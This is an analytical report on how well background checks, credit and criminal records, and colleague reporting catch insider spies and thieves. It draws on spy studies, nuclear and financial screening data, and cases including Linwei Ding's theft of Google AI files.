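A 2006 study by Band and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute compared spies with insiders who had sabotaged computer systems, looking for signs that appeared after hiring. According to Herbig's summary, most people in both groups had personal traits that raised their risk, such as reacting badly to stress or breaking rules to meet financial needs. Stressful events, including discipline by the employer, often came before the act. Colleagues could often have noticed worrying behaviour, and in many cases the organisation ignored or missed rule violations.

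If spies and saboteurs tend to react badly to stress and resent being disciplined, an attentive manager has more to go on than a credit agency. Plenty of loyal people do the same, but the study again has no comparison group to show how many. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of known spies had shown at least one of the problems listed in the government's criteria for granting clearances. They warned, however, that these problems are too common among cleared staff, and spying too rare, for any of them to predict it.

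The 80% alone is little help in identifying spies. If, hypothetically, a quarter of loyal staff had shown such a problem, spies would be 3.2 times as likely as loyal staff to have one. At Lang's rate of one spy per 100,000 people, someone with a problem would have about a 1 in 31,000 chance of being a spy. The 80% also doesn't measure how many spies had criminal records, because the criteria cover drinking, drug use, foreign influence and much else.

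Reported changes in behaviour were rarer than the usual advice to watch for them might suggest. Herbig found reports that the behaviour of 29 of the 209, or 14%, had changed radically before or during their spying. Unexplained wealth was reported more often, for 44 people. She notes that people dislike reporting on colleagues, so the true numbers are probably higher.

That reluctance matters for any lab that copies the nuclear industry's behavioural observation. In a national poll that PERSEREC sponsored in 1994, respondents split evenly between those who would report a colleague's security violation at once and those who would first ask the colleague to stop. *Economic Espionage*, by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes an experiment that tested employees' conduct. The researchers wrote three messages modelled on ones that foreign recruiters had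 used, each a clearer approach than the last. No more than 39% of incidents were reported to security. Failing to report a suspicious message is far less serious than accepting the offer, but a lab that relied on staff to report such approaches would probably not hear of most of them.

Government re-screening did not reliably catch people who were already spying. At least six Americans kept their clearances through re-screening while they spied. John Walker, who ran a spy ring in the Navy, retired in the 1970s to avoid a reinvestigation. He recruited his best friend, his brother and his son as insurance against losing his own access, so the ring kept spying after he retired.

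A 2009 PERSEREC report that Herbig cites found that insiders often choose their departure from a job, voluntary or not, as the time to steal or do damage. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at the defence company Lockheed, was unhappy with his early retirement terms in 1989 and took classified papers on Navy stealth programmes when he left. He later tried to sell them for $100,000 to buyers who turned out to be the FBI. He is one of the closer matches in the database to an engineer at a private lab.

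### What the gaps do to the estimate

The debt figures give a rough way to test the 20% assumed in the worked example. The table below assumes that a credit check at hiring finds every debt a person has then. It ignores criminal records, and spies who had paid off a debt before they began spying. The table varies how many of the 33% who were in debt when they started spying already owed the money when they were hired. Herbig's figures don't include that share.

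| Share of indebted spies who already had the debt at hiring | Spies flagged | Spies missed, out of 5 | Likelihood ratio if 5% of loyal staff are flagged | Likelihood ratio if 10% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 3.4 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Half | 16% | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| A quarter | 8% | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

So the assumed ratio of 4 is near the top of the plausible range. Even in the most favourable row, the check misses about two-thirds of the spies.

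Biases in the data push these figures in both directions. Hindsight is the bias that most makes the check look more effective than it is. After an arrest, reporters and investigators search a spy's life for money trouble, but they don't do the same for loyal colleagues. A 33% debt rate among spies therefore can't fairly be compared with the rate an ordinary credit check would find among everyone else.

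Earlier vetting has the opposite effect, because most of these spies had already passed a government check that would have turned away some people with bad records before they could spy. Suppose 1,000 future spies and 1,000 loyal people apply for jobs, and 200 of the future spies and 50 of the loyal people have a bad record. If vetting rejects nine in ten of those with bad records, 820 future spies get in, and only 20 of them, or 2.4%, have a bad record. A researcher who compared that with the 5% among loyal applicants would conclude that bad records have nothing to do with spying, even though the check kept out 180 future spies.

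Spies should be compared with loyal people who passed the same vetting. In this example, 955 loyal people get in, and 5 of them, or about 0.5%, have a bad record. The ratio between the two groups is then 4.7, close to the true figure of 4. The lack of this comparison group is therefore a serious problem.

Vetting normally screens out people like Randy Jeffries, so they rarely appear in the data. He had lost a clerk's job at the FBI and spent several years in drug rehabilitation before he became a messenger for a Washington firm that transcribed classified testimony. He had no clearance, and the firm had lied to government auditors about its security. Two months into the job, in 1985, he took classified pages home and offered them to the Soviets. A call to his previous employer would probably have stopped him. If Coxon is right that leading AI labs run no background checks, their staff have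 not been screened this way, and a first check might find more than the PERSEREC figures suggest.

Credit checks are probably less useful for screening AI engineers than government staff. Until 1990, about half of the known spies were in the military, and most of those were enlisted people on modest pay. Engineers at leading labs earn far more, so fewer of them are likely to have the debts that a credit report shows. Motives have also shifted. Of the 67 spies who began since 1990, 25 spied mainly for money and 24 spied only or mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause, which a credit report does not show.

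## How the checks perform in nuclear power and finance

Studies of known spies have no comparison group of loyal colleagues. Researchers can make that kind of comparison in finance, though for broker misconduct rather than spying. FINRA publishes the disciplinary history of every broker it registers, so researchers can follow brokers with and without a record for years and measure how well the record could help an employer predict later misconduct.

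### Financial advisers who reoffend

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, followed about 1.2 million US advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted only six of the 23 types of entry in FINRA's adviser files as misconduct. These include customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award, final regulatory and criminal findings, and departures after an allegation. They left out personal bankruptcies and complaints that the adviser defeated.

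In any one year, 0.60% of advisers had a new misconduct entry. Advisers with an earlier entry were five times as likely as the average adviser to get one, and the gap remained among advisers in the same firm, county and year. Advisers stayed in the data for an average of 3.6 years after a first entry, and 27% of them got a second. At 0.60% a year, chance alone would have given about 2% of them a second entry.

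About 7% of advisers have a misconduct entry somewhere in their career. If they are five times as likely as the average adviser to offend in a given year, a check that flagged all of them would catch about 36% of that year's offenders and flag about 7% of everyone else. That is a likelihood ratio of about 5, close to the 4 assumed for spies in the worked example. The check would miss nearly two-thirds of the offenders, because they had no earlier entry.

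The check is still worth running on advisers because misconduct among them is fairly common. An adviser with a record has roughly a 1 in 33 chance of new misconduct within the year, while a flagged employee in the worked example had about a 1 in 250 chance of being a spy.

An old entry is less informative than a new one. In the year after an entry, 11% of advisers got another, though some of these may have come from the same dispute as the first. The figure was about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth, still two and a half times the average. If bank crimes follow a similar pattern, the seven-year limit on most section 19 bars lets people work again while their records are still slightly informative.

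A record is also more useful when a few people do most of the harm. Egan and colleagues compare misconduct by financial advisers with malpractice cases against doctors. The yearly rates are similar, at about 1%, but more than half of all doctors eventually face a malpractice case, while misconduct is confined to about 8% of advisers. A hospital therefore probably learns less from a malpractice record than a brokerage does from a misconduct record.

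This kind of check is a poor fit for espionage because it relies on offenders being caught and then applying for similar jobs. About half of the advisers' misconduct entries arose from disputes that ended in the customer's favour, after the customer noticed a loss and complained. A company whose files an employee has copied still has the files, and may never find out. Advisers who are caught also tend to stay in the business. Roughly half keep their jobs into the following year, and 44% of those who lose them find another in the industry within a year. A person convicted of spying usually goes to prison and doesn't apply for the same kind of job again, so employers almost never see an applicant with an espionage record, and a future first-time spy has no earlier offence for them to find.

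Even good records of misconduct help only if employers act on them. Financial advisers' records are public, yet some firms hire offenders anyway, and the firms that hire more of them are also less likely to fire people for new misconduct. An AI lab might also overlook a bad record if it badly needed one of the few people who understood a technique.

### Criminal and credit records in other jobs

Outside finance, criminal records predict behaviour at work much less well. In *Criminal background and job performance*, Minor, Persico and Weiss studied 10,699 people hired into sales or customer service between 2008 and 2014, using data from a hiring consultancy whose clients mostly ran call centres. Of these people, 11.5% had a criminal record. Employers dismissed 4.5% of the whole group for misconduct, which can include absenteeism and swearing.

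Sales staff with a criminal record were about 34% more likely than other sales staff to lose their jobs for misconduct. The link was weaker in customer service and may have been due to chance. If 11.5% of the sales staff had records, about 15% of those dismissed for misconduct would have had one, compared with 11% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so an employer can infer very little about any one person from a record.

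People with records also stayed in their jobs about 19 days longer on average, mainly because they were less likely to quit. Employers probably chose them with extra care. After accounting for location, position and job history, applicants with a record were about 4 percentage points less likely to be hired, compared with an overall hiring rate of about 20%. The applicants with records who were turned away might have behaved worse, which would make records look less informative than they are.

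Minor and colleagues also compared firms that had information about criminal records with firms that did not, across 21,300 workers, and found no detectable difference in dismissals for misconduct. This was not an experiment, because firms choose whether to check, and those with more to fear from dishonest staff may check more often. But unlike most of this research, it measures the effect of running the check.

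Other studies of criminal records are no more encouraging for screeners. In a study of the US armed forces that Minor and colleagues summarise, people with felony records were no more likely than others to leave for performance reasons, including misconduct, while people with lesser offences did worse. Recruiters may examine applicants with felonies more closely and admit only the most promising. Griffith (2020) found that a criminal record did not predict job performance among 627 customer service representatives at a telecommunications firm, though a good performer can still be dishonest.

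Studies disagree on whether financial history predicts harmful behaviour at work. Oppler and colleagues, in *The Relationship Between Financial History and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (2008), studied 2,519 employees and found that those with worrying financial histories were more likely to behave in ways that harmed the organisation. Bernerth and colleagues (2012) compared credit scores with supervisors' ratings. Employees with higher scores did better work and were more helpful, but the scores did not predict workplace deviance, the outcome that matters for security screening. The two studies used different measures, since a credit score is a single number while a financial history can include specific problems such as unpaid debts. Even if Oppler and colleagues are right, harmful behaviour at work includes much besides passing secrets to a foreign government.

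### Nobody publishes how many people nuclear plants refuse

There appears to be no public official count of the people nuclear plants refuse or whose access they later withdraw, though that would be the obvious measure of the checks. The NRC publishes the plants' drug and alcohol test results, but those concern fitness for duty.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010) gives one likely reason. The NRC could not directly search the Personnel Access Data System, where plants kept their access records. Inspectors phoned a plant for data, and one described having to look over an employee's shoulder during a site visit. The auditors wrote that this limited inspectors' ability to look for trends before an inspection, and recommended that the NRC obtain direct access. The released version of the audit has many passages blacked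 out, and the rest contains no figure for refusals.

We would still learn little about spies from a count of refusals. Suppose plants refused 1,000 people a year, 1 applicant in 100,000 was a spy, and plants were four times as likely to refuse a spy as any other applicant. The refusals would then include about one spy every 25 years. Most refused applicants have presumably failed a drug test, hidden an arrest or falsified something on the form. To judge how well the checks catch spies, someone would have to investigate a sample of refused applicants for links to a foreign intelligence service.

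### Sharif Mobley

Sharif Mobley's case prompted that audit. Yemen arrested and charged him in March 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Between 2002 and 2008 he had worked as a labourer with unescorted access at six American nuclear plants. He was only suspected of membership, and the audit contains no allegation that a government recruited him, so he is not an example of a state-recruited insider. His case does test whether a plant can notice when a worker it has already approved becomes dangerous.

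He did routine work, carrying supplies and helping with maintenance, according to the plant operator's notice, which Three Mile Island Alert's *Security* page reproduces. The operator saw no sign that he had compromised the station's security. He had no access to computer systems or Safeguards Information.

NRC managers, relying on conversations with the plants, told the auditors that they had no evidence Mobley had been "radicalized" before his last job, at the neighbouring Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey. If he had not been, a criminal search, a credit report and a psychological test at Limerick or Three Mile Island could not have revealed views he did not yet hold. He spent 76 weeks at Salem and Hope Creek and only 12 weeks in total at the other four plants, where supervisors had little time to get to know him.

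His colleagues were better placed to notice warning signs. After his arrest, industry investigators learned that he had told co-workers they were brothers in the union but should look out if a holy war came. He had called non-Muslims infidels, and others had seen unusual websites on his personal computer, including one showing a mushroom cloud. One employee who had known him since 2002 was aware of this, but it came out only during the investigation.

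Behavioural observation is the part of the nuclear regime meant to bring such things to light. The audit suggests it failed to do so because of its training, which taught staff to recognise drug and alcohol abuse, tiredness, shaking hands, temper outbursts and withdrawal from other people. NRC inspectors described the programme as essentially teaching people to spot colleagues who were abusing substances. A worker with this training might not think to report a remark about holy war. The auditors wanted changes to the training requirements, but the NRC blacked out the exact recommendation.

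Better training would also have drawbacks. Many harmless people believe that their own religion is the only true one, and a plant that encouraged staff to report this belief would collect many false positives. The remark about holy war was more specific, and the obvious response was a conversation with a supervisor. An AI lab would face the same difficulty with political talk, since many loyal engineers criticise the US government or speak well of the country they come from.

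The auditors also found weaknesses that would matter more for espionage. The personal history questionnaires did not ask about foreign travel, although one interviewee suggested that they should. The question would have helped in Mobley's case only if he had made a revealing trip before he left his last plant job. Industry and NRC staff said many former employers would confirm dates of employment but refuse to discuss performance, for fear of a lawsuit. A plant could then rely on a co-worker or a reference from the application, or simply confirm the job from a pay stub or tax form.

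The brokerage industry's departure notices reduce this problem, but AI labs have no equivalent. A lab that asked a competitor about a departing researcher would probably learn little more than the researcher's employment dates.

By the time of the audit, the NRC had made what its Office of the Inspector General called initial enhancements to parts of the programme. It was also reviewing its work with the FBI's watchlist office, then called the Terrorist Screening Center, with which it had signed an agreement in 2006. Security Magazine reported that the agency planned to improve its procedures. Checking workers against the watchlist can catch someone the government already suspects of terrorism, but an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service would not normally be on it.

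### Ching Ning Guey

Ching Ning Guey's case is closer to what AI labs fear. He was a senior manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility with several nuclear reactors, from 2010 to 2014. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to taking part in the development of special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium, outside the United States. US law requires government permission for such work. The court kept the case sealed until April 2016.

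Guey admitted travelling to China and accepting payment for restricted nuclear information, according to VOA. He passed on three reports by the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for the electricity industry, and received $15,555, according to UPI's *Former Nuclear Power Plant Employee Admits To Selling Secrets To China*. The reports went to China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company. Prosecutors had also charged him with conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, but he pleaded guilty only to the nuclear count. His plea therefore establishes that he gave restricted help to a Chinese state company, but not whether he knowingly acted as an agent of the Chinese government.

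Szuhsiung Ho, who had known him since the early 1990s, enlisted him. Ho was a nuclear engineer who ran a consulting firm and advised the Chinese company. He assembled a network of American experts for the company and received a 24-month sentence in August 2017, according to the Justice Department. He too pleaded guilty to the nuclear offence, and prosecutors agreed to drop the remaining charges. His lawyers said he had acted for money and to make Chinese nuclear power cheaper.

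Guey may already have been helping the Chinese side for six years when TVA hired him in 2010. Security Affairs' *Former TVA manager admits China paid him for nuclear secrets* dates his recruitment to 2004, when he worked for the utility Florida Power & Light and passed on information about outage times, the periods when a reactor is shut down. If this single trade-press account is right, Guey was in effect a repeat offender when he applied to TVA. Brokerage customers who lose money complain, and their complaints go on file, but Florida Power & Light apparently did not know what Guey had done, so TVA could not have learned of it by calling the utility.

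The table lists what each check could have shown about Mobley and Guey, inferred from public facts because neither man's screening file is public.

| Check | Mobley, 2002–2008 | Guey, 2010–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | No sign of a false name | No sign of a false name |
| Criminal record | Nothing that led a plant to refuse him | Probably nothing, since his plea came in 2015 |
| Credit report | Nothing about his views | Outside income does not appear as a debt |
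| Former employers | Often only dates of employment | Only what Florida Power & Light knew |
| Colleagues' reports | His remarks, if anyone had passed them on | His payments or contacts, if a colleague had known |
| Questions about foreign travel and work (not required) | Useful only if he travelled before leaving | Trips to China and his connection with Ho, if he answered truthfully |

Only the check in the last row would have given TVA much chance of finding Guey's connection when it hired him, and even then he could have lied. An employer can dismiss someone for a false answer, but only if it later learns the truth.

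TVA learned through its own investigators that Guey had supplied sensitive information. According to King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case* (2017), he admitted this to TVA's Office of the Inspector General, and TVA contacted the FBI. He then cooperated in the case against Ho. King's College London does not explain what first made the investigators suspicious. The TVA Office of the Inspector General (2017) credits its own investigation with a conviction that matches Ho's. The office had 103 staff, and its agents had been sworn federal law enforcement officers since 2004, with powers that an AI lab's security team cannot have.

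King's College London says better training might have protected TVA's information, but it reports that TVA appears to have told Guey that this kind of transfer needed authorization. Officials said he and Ho never sought it, according to AP's *Ex-TVA manager says he passed nuclear information to China*. Training can help an engineer who doesn't know the rules, but Guey apparently knew them. King's College London's other lessons are mainly about export controls, and it did not propose changing background checks.

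Ho's other contacts include people no employer's screening would have covered. A Justice Department court filing describes a former engineer at one American company and another man who left a power company in 1987 to start a technical services firm. Both could have had valuable information without entering a plant. AI researchers who leave a lab also take much of what they know with them, and screening people for access to the lab does not prevent that.

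### Banks and the Federal Reserve

Few public cases involve a foreign government directing an insider at a regulated bank. Intelligence services may have less use for a bank's secrets than for a reactor's or an AI lab's. A bank that discovers an insider may prefer to dismiss the person quietly, and the government may keep a counterintelligence case secret. The shortage of cases can't be credited to section 19 or the fingerprint rule, since neither screens for spies.

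The closest well-known case is that of John Rogers, a senior adviser at the Federal Reserve Board until 2021. In January 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with conspiring to commit economic espionage and making false statements. They alleged that from at least 2018 he collected confidential material, including briefing books for the Fed's governors and information about the committee that sets interest rates. According to the indictment, he pretended to teach classes while sharing the material with people who worked for Chinese intelligence and posed as graduate students. Prosecutors also said that a Chinese university paid him about $450,000 in 2023 as a part-time professor. The indictment does not prove these allegations or that China recruited him.

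The Fed is neither an insured bank nor a brokerage, so Rogers's case does not test the finance rules directly, but it does show how timing affects a check. Rogers became a senior adviser in 2010, eight years before the earliest conduct that prosecutors described, so on their account a check then would have come too early. The university salary came two years after he left. A review of his travel and teaching in China while he worked at the Fed would have been more likely to catch him, although many economists visit Chinese universities for ordinary reasons.

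Like Guey, Rogers was questioned by an inspector general, in his case the Fed's, in February 2020. Prosecutors say he lied in that interview about his contacts and about passing on sensitive information. The charges came almost five years later, so someone was suspicious long before the case became public.

### What three failures can prove

Mobley, Guey and Rogers are known because the authorities arrested or charged them. A plant that refused an applicant sent by a foreign service may never have learned about the connection. If a service decided not to try because it expected a fingerprint check, there would be no record of the decision. The three public failures are therefore consistent with the checks having stopped 300 recruits or none.

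The three cases also do not test the record checks equally well. Guey's is the best test, because he admitted helping a state-owned company and may have been doing so before TVA hired him. No one has alleged that Mobley was working for a state, and the case against Rogers rests on an indictment. The weaknesses that auditors documented exist regardless of how many recruits the checks have stopped. Former employers held back what they knew, and nobody had trained Mobley's colleagues to recognize his remarks as reportable. A lab could train its own staff, but it would need other employers to cooperate in sharing what they know.

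## The Google case: what screening would have shown about Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, did work close to what AI labs want to protect. He copied confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers while setting up a company in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, so only the theft convictions stand, and both sides are appealing.

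The court papers give dates for nearly everything Ding did, so we can ask what each nuclear and banking check would have covered, and when, if Google had followed those industries' rules.

### From arrival to the FBI search

Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, which cites the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Most of the details below come from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). These are allegations, and the jury did not have to decide every one, but the judge upheld the theft convictions that rest on the indictment's main facts.

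| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Ding arrives in the United States |
| 20 February 2019 | He signs Google's employment agreement, which bars outside work related to Google's business |
| 13 May 2019 | He starts work on software for Google's supercomputing data centres |
| 2021 | He becomes a permanent resident |
| 21 May 2022 | He starts uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account |
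| 13 June 2022 | Emails begin to arrive about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company |
| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | He stays in China, and from about December joins investor meetings for Rongshu |
| 17 April 2023 | Rongshu's chief executive tells investors that Ding is its chief technology officer |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last upload in the series |
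| By 30 May 2023 | He has founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applies for a place at MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup programme |
| 24 November 2023 | He pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | From China, he uploads more files to a second personal account |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | Another employee scans his badge at Google's offices |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that he does not intend to leave |
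| December 2023 | He applies to a talent programme in Shanghai |
| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing pitch, cuts off his access and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home |

Rongshu offered Ding 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. The company was developing software to speed up machine learning on graphics chips, work close to his own at Google. Zhisuan proposed to build cluster management software, which divides work among thousands of chips. Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

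Prosecutors say he copied the files by pasting their contents into the notes application on his Google laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. This helped him avoid immediate detection, although Google monitored some transfers out of its network and logged employees' activity.

The number of files Ding allegedly took rose from more than 500 in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) to more than 1,000 in the 2025 version. After the verdict, the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* put the total at more than two thousand pages. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports a government total of 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages.

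These figures may all be compatible. Bloomberg Government's opening-day report mentions "over 100 documents" containing proprietary technology. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives the number as 105, though it seems to count pages rather than documents. If 105 of the 1,255 documents held the alleged trade secrets, those 105 could account for the two thousand pages.

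Google noticed the uploads of 2 December within six days. Ding told its investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work there, and signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy. He did not mention the files he had uploaded earlier. He then downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. The Justice Department dates the download to less than two weeks before he resigned, so it came after the signed statement. Google found the earlier files only three weeks after he signed the statement, once it had learned that he had appeared in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The indictment does not explain how Google learned this.

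The badge scans made Ding appear to be at the office when he was in China. Google had an automatic alert for employees whose badge and network login appeared in different places, so the scans could have exposed him if he had logged in from a Chinese address on those days. The indictment does not mention any such alert. Investigators found the scans on camera footage on 29 December.

### The nuclear and banking checks, date by date

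Both indictments list Google's security measures at length but do not mention a background check, and Google's hiring file on Ding is not public. The table therefore shows what screening would have shown if Google had applied the nuclear and financial rules in full when it hired him.

| Check | Date | What it could have found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: identity | Early 2019 | A mismatch in his social security number or visa status |
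| Nuclear: FBI fingerprint check | Early 2019 | Any arrests or convictions up to then |
| Nuclear: credit | Early 2019 | Debts, probably going back to soon after 2010 |
| Nuclear: employment | Early 2019, covering 2016 to 2019 | Dates, reasons for leaving, whether a firm would rehire him |
| Nuclear: references | Early 2019 | Acquaintances' opinions of his reliability |
| Nuclear: psychological assessment | Early 2019 | Signs of a disorder affecting reliability |
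| Nuclear: re-check for sensitive jobs | By May 2022, then by May 2025 | New arrests or debts |
| Nuclear: re-check for other jobs | By May 2024 | Nothing, because he had left |
| Nuclear: observation by colleagues | May 2019 to January 2024 | His long absence and the badge scans |
| Banks: section 19 inquiry | Early 2019 | Convictions for dishonesty |
| Securities firms: SEC fingerprint check | Early 2019 | The same FBI file |
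| Securities firms: FINRA review | 2019, covering about 2009 onwards | Gaps or false entries in his job history, and public records |

The hiring checks came three years before his first known upload, so they could have warned Google only about some earlier problem. Neither indictment accuses him of taking anything from a previous employer, though that doesn't mean his record was clean. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives his standard sentencing range as zero to six months, the lowest in the federal guidelines. Because the guidelines raise the range for defendants with past convictions, he is unlikely to have had a serious criminal record. The range doesn't reflect debts, dismissals, or arrests that never led to a conviction.

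Ding's time in the United States matters most for the credit check. He had lived there for about nine years, so if he opened a credit account within the first two, he had the seven years of American credit history that would let a nuclear plant skip requesting his records from abroad. A credit report in 2022 would not have shown the Rongshu offer.

The repeat checks would have narrowly missed him. If Google had put him on the three-year cycle for sensitive jobs, counting from the day he started, it would have had to finish the first re-check by 13 May 2022, eight days before he began uploading. The next would have been due in May 2025, more than a year after a grand jury indicted him. On the ordinary five-year cycle, Google would never have re-checked him. Continuous vetting would not have helped either, because he was not arrested until March 2024.

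Of the nuclear measures, only observation by colleagues could have turned up anything while he was stealing. He spent 147 days in China during the main series of uploads. Google told employees to report remote work abroad and automatically limited the network access of anyone travelling to China, but it is unclear from the indictment whether Google knew about this trip. A supervisor doing a nuclear-style yearly review might have asked where he had been, though long visits to one's home country are common and usually innocent.

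The employee who scanned Ding's badge, an intern according to press reports, knew much more, because Ding had asked for periodic scans while he travelled. If the intern had reported this on 4 December, as the nuclear rule would have required, Google could have started looking 25 days sooner and perhaps stopped Ding's download to his own computer. But the main series of uploads had ended seven months earlier.

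The banking rules would have added very little, since they mostly look for convictions and none is known before January 2026.

### Records that those checks leave out

Most of the useful information about Ding was in records that neither a nuclear plant nor a bank has to check. The next table gives the first date on which each record could have revealed something.

| Record | Who held it | First date | Time since first upload |
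|---|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Google | 21 May 2022 | None |
| Emails about the Rongshu offer | Ding and Rongshu | 13 June 2022 | 23 days |
| Travel to China | Airlines and border authorities | 29 October 2022 | 5 months |
| Rongshu investor meetings | People who attended | About December 2022 | 6 to 7 months |
| Zhisuan's entry in a Chinese company register | The registry | Probably by 30 May 2023 | Up to 12 months |
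| MiraclePlus investment agreement | The parties | 20 November 2023 | 18 months |
| Beijing investor conference | Organisers and audience | 24 November 2023 | 18 months |
| Talent programme application | Ding, and the programme once he applied | December 2023 | 18 to 19 months |

A foreign-tie review at hiring would have found that Ding was a Chinese citizen, as are many loyal AI researchers in the United States. The business ties in the court papers all date from 2022 or later, so Google would have had to repeat the review during his employment to find them.

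Even a repeated review would have come too late for some of the material. The first indictment dated the theft of design documents for Google's cluster management system, the kind of system Zhisuan later proposed to build, to about 1 June 2022, twelve days before the first Rongshu email it describes. Rongshu may have approached Ding earlier, since Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports prosecutors as saying that the thefts began when the company was courting him. If so, the approach was a private conversation, and an employer would have had no file to search.

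Zhisuan could not have appeared in a company register until its founders registered it. In June 2026 the judge described Zhisuan as a company Ding was still forming with a business partner in China during the main uploads, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). If the partner alone had registered it, a search for Ding's name would have missed it. Rongshu's register entry might not have named him either, because he was to be an executive and not necessarily an owner.

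Still, a register search in summer 2023 might have led Google to the files in his cloud account months before he pitched investors, tried to leave the country or copied the files to his own computer. That would have helped, even though the files had already left Google's network.

Google could also have asked him about outside work on a yearly form, but he is very unlikely to have answered truthfully. His employment agreement already barred outside work related to Google's business, so he would have had to admit breaking it. He told Google about neither company, and he signed a false statement when an investigator questioned him in December 2023. A company register or an investor event is useful because he did not control what it revealed.

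The best evidence was in Google's logs from the day of Ding's first upload. Google searched his network history on 29 December 2023, nineteen months later, and quickly found the whole series of uploads. It could have run that search on 8 December, when it already knew he had moved files to a personal account, but it accepted his statement instead.

### The verdict, the acquittal and the appeals

The 2024 indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft and did not accuse him of trying to help the Chinese government. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced it with an indictment on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret. To support the espionage counts, they cited a November 2023 presentation that quoted Chinese government policies on AI, his talent programme application, and a December 2023 memo about selling Zhisuan's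 services to government agencies and universities.

Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, writing in an order quoted by Courthouse News that the statute does not require such involvement. But he was already sceptical about the facts, and called the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

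At trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents, that they were not trade secrets, and that nobody had shown he meant to use them for his startup or for China. Prosecutors argued that he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government by working on an AI supercomputer and custom chips. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January. An FBI official then said that Ding had stolen the technology on behalf of China's government, which is more than the statute requires prosecutors to prove.

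The espionage counts covered thefts between June 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of Ding's plans involving the Chinese state came from autumn 2023. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that he could have had the plan as early as May 2022. They also argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same crime, which would have extended the crime to a time when the evidence of intent was stronger. Chhabria doubted this because prosecutors had not told the jury that the download was itself a theft of trade secrets.

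The judge upheld the theft convictions later that month, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found that the trial had produced no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding planned to hand trade secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

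*Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the ruling also called Ding's conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026), a commentary by two lawyers, concludes that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof that he meant to help a foreign government. Yet at sentencing Chhabria described a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the first is mainly about Ding's dealings in China and the second about the copying.

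Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, and the defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

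On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the firm behind MiraclePlus and on three of its affiliates under a 2023 law on trade-secret theft. It said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but the indictment describes a signed agreement giving an affiliated company seven percent. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

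### How far the case supports the argument against screening

Ding's case is strong evidence that a check at hiring can come too early. He had worked at Google for three years before his first known upload, the dates are well established, and his theft convictions have survived one challenge. The case is also strong evidence that an engineer can run a foreign business for months without his employer finding out. One case cannot show how common either problem is, particularly since Google caught him partly because he pitched his company in front of an audience.

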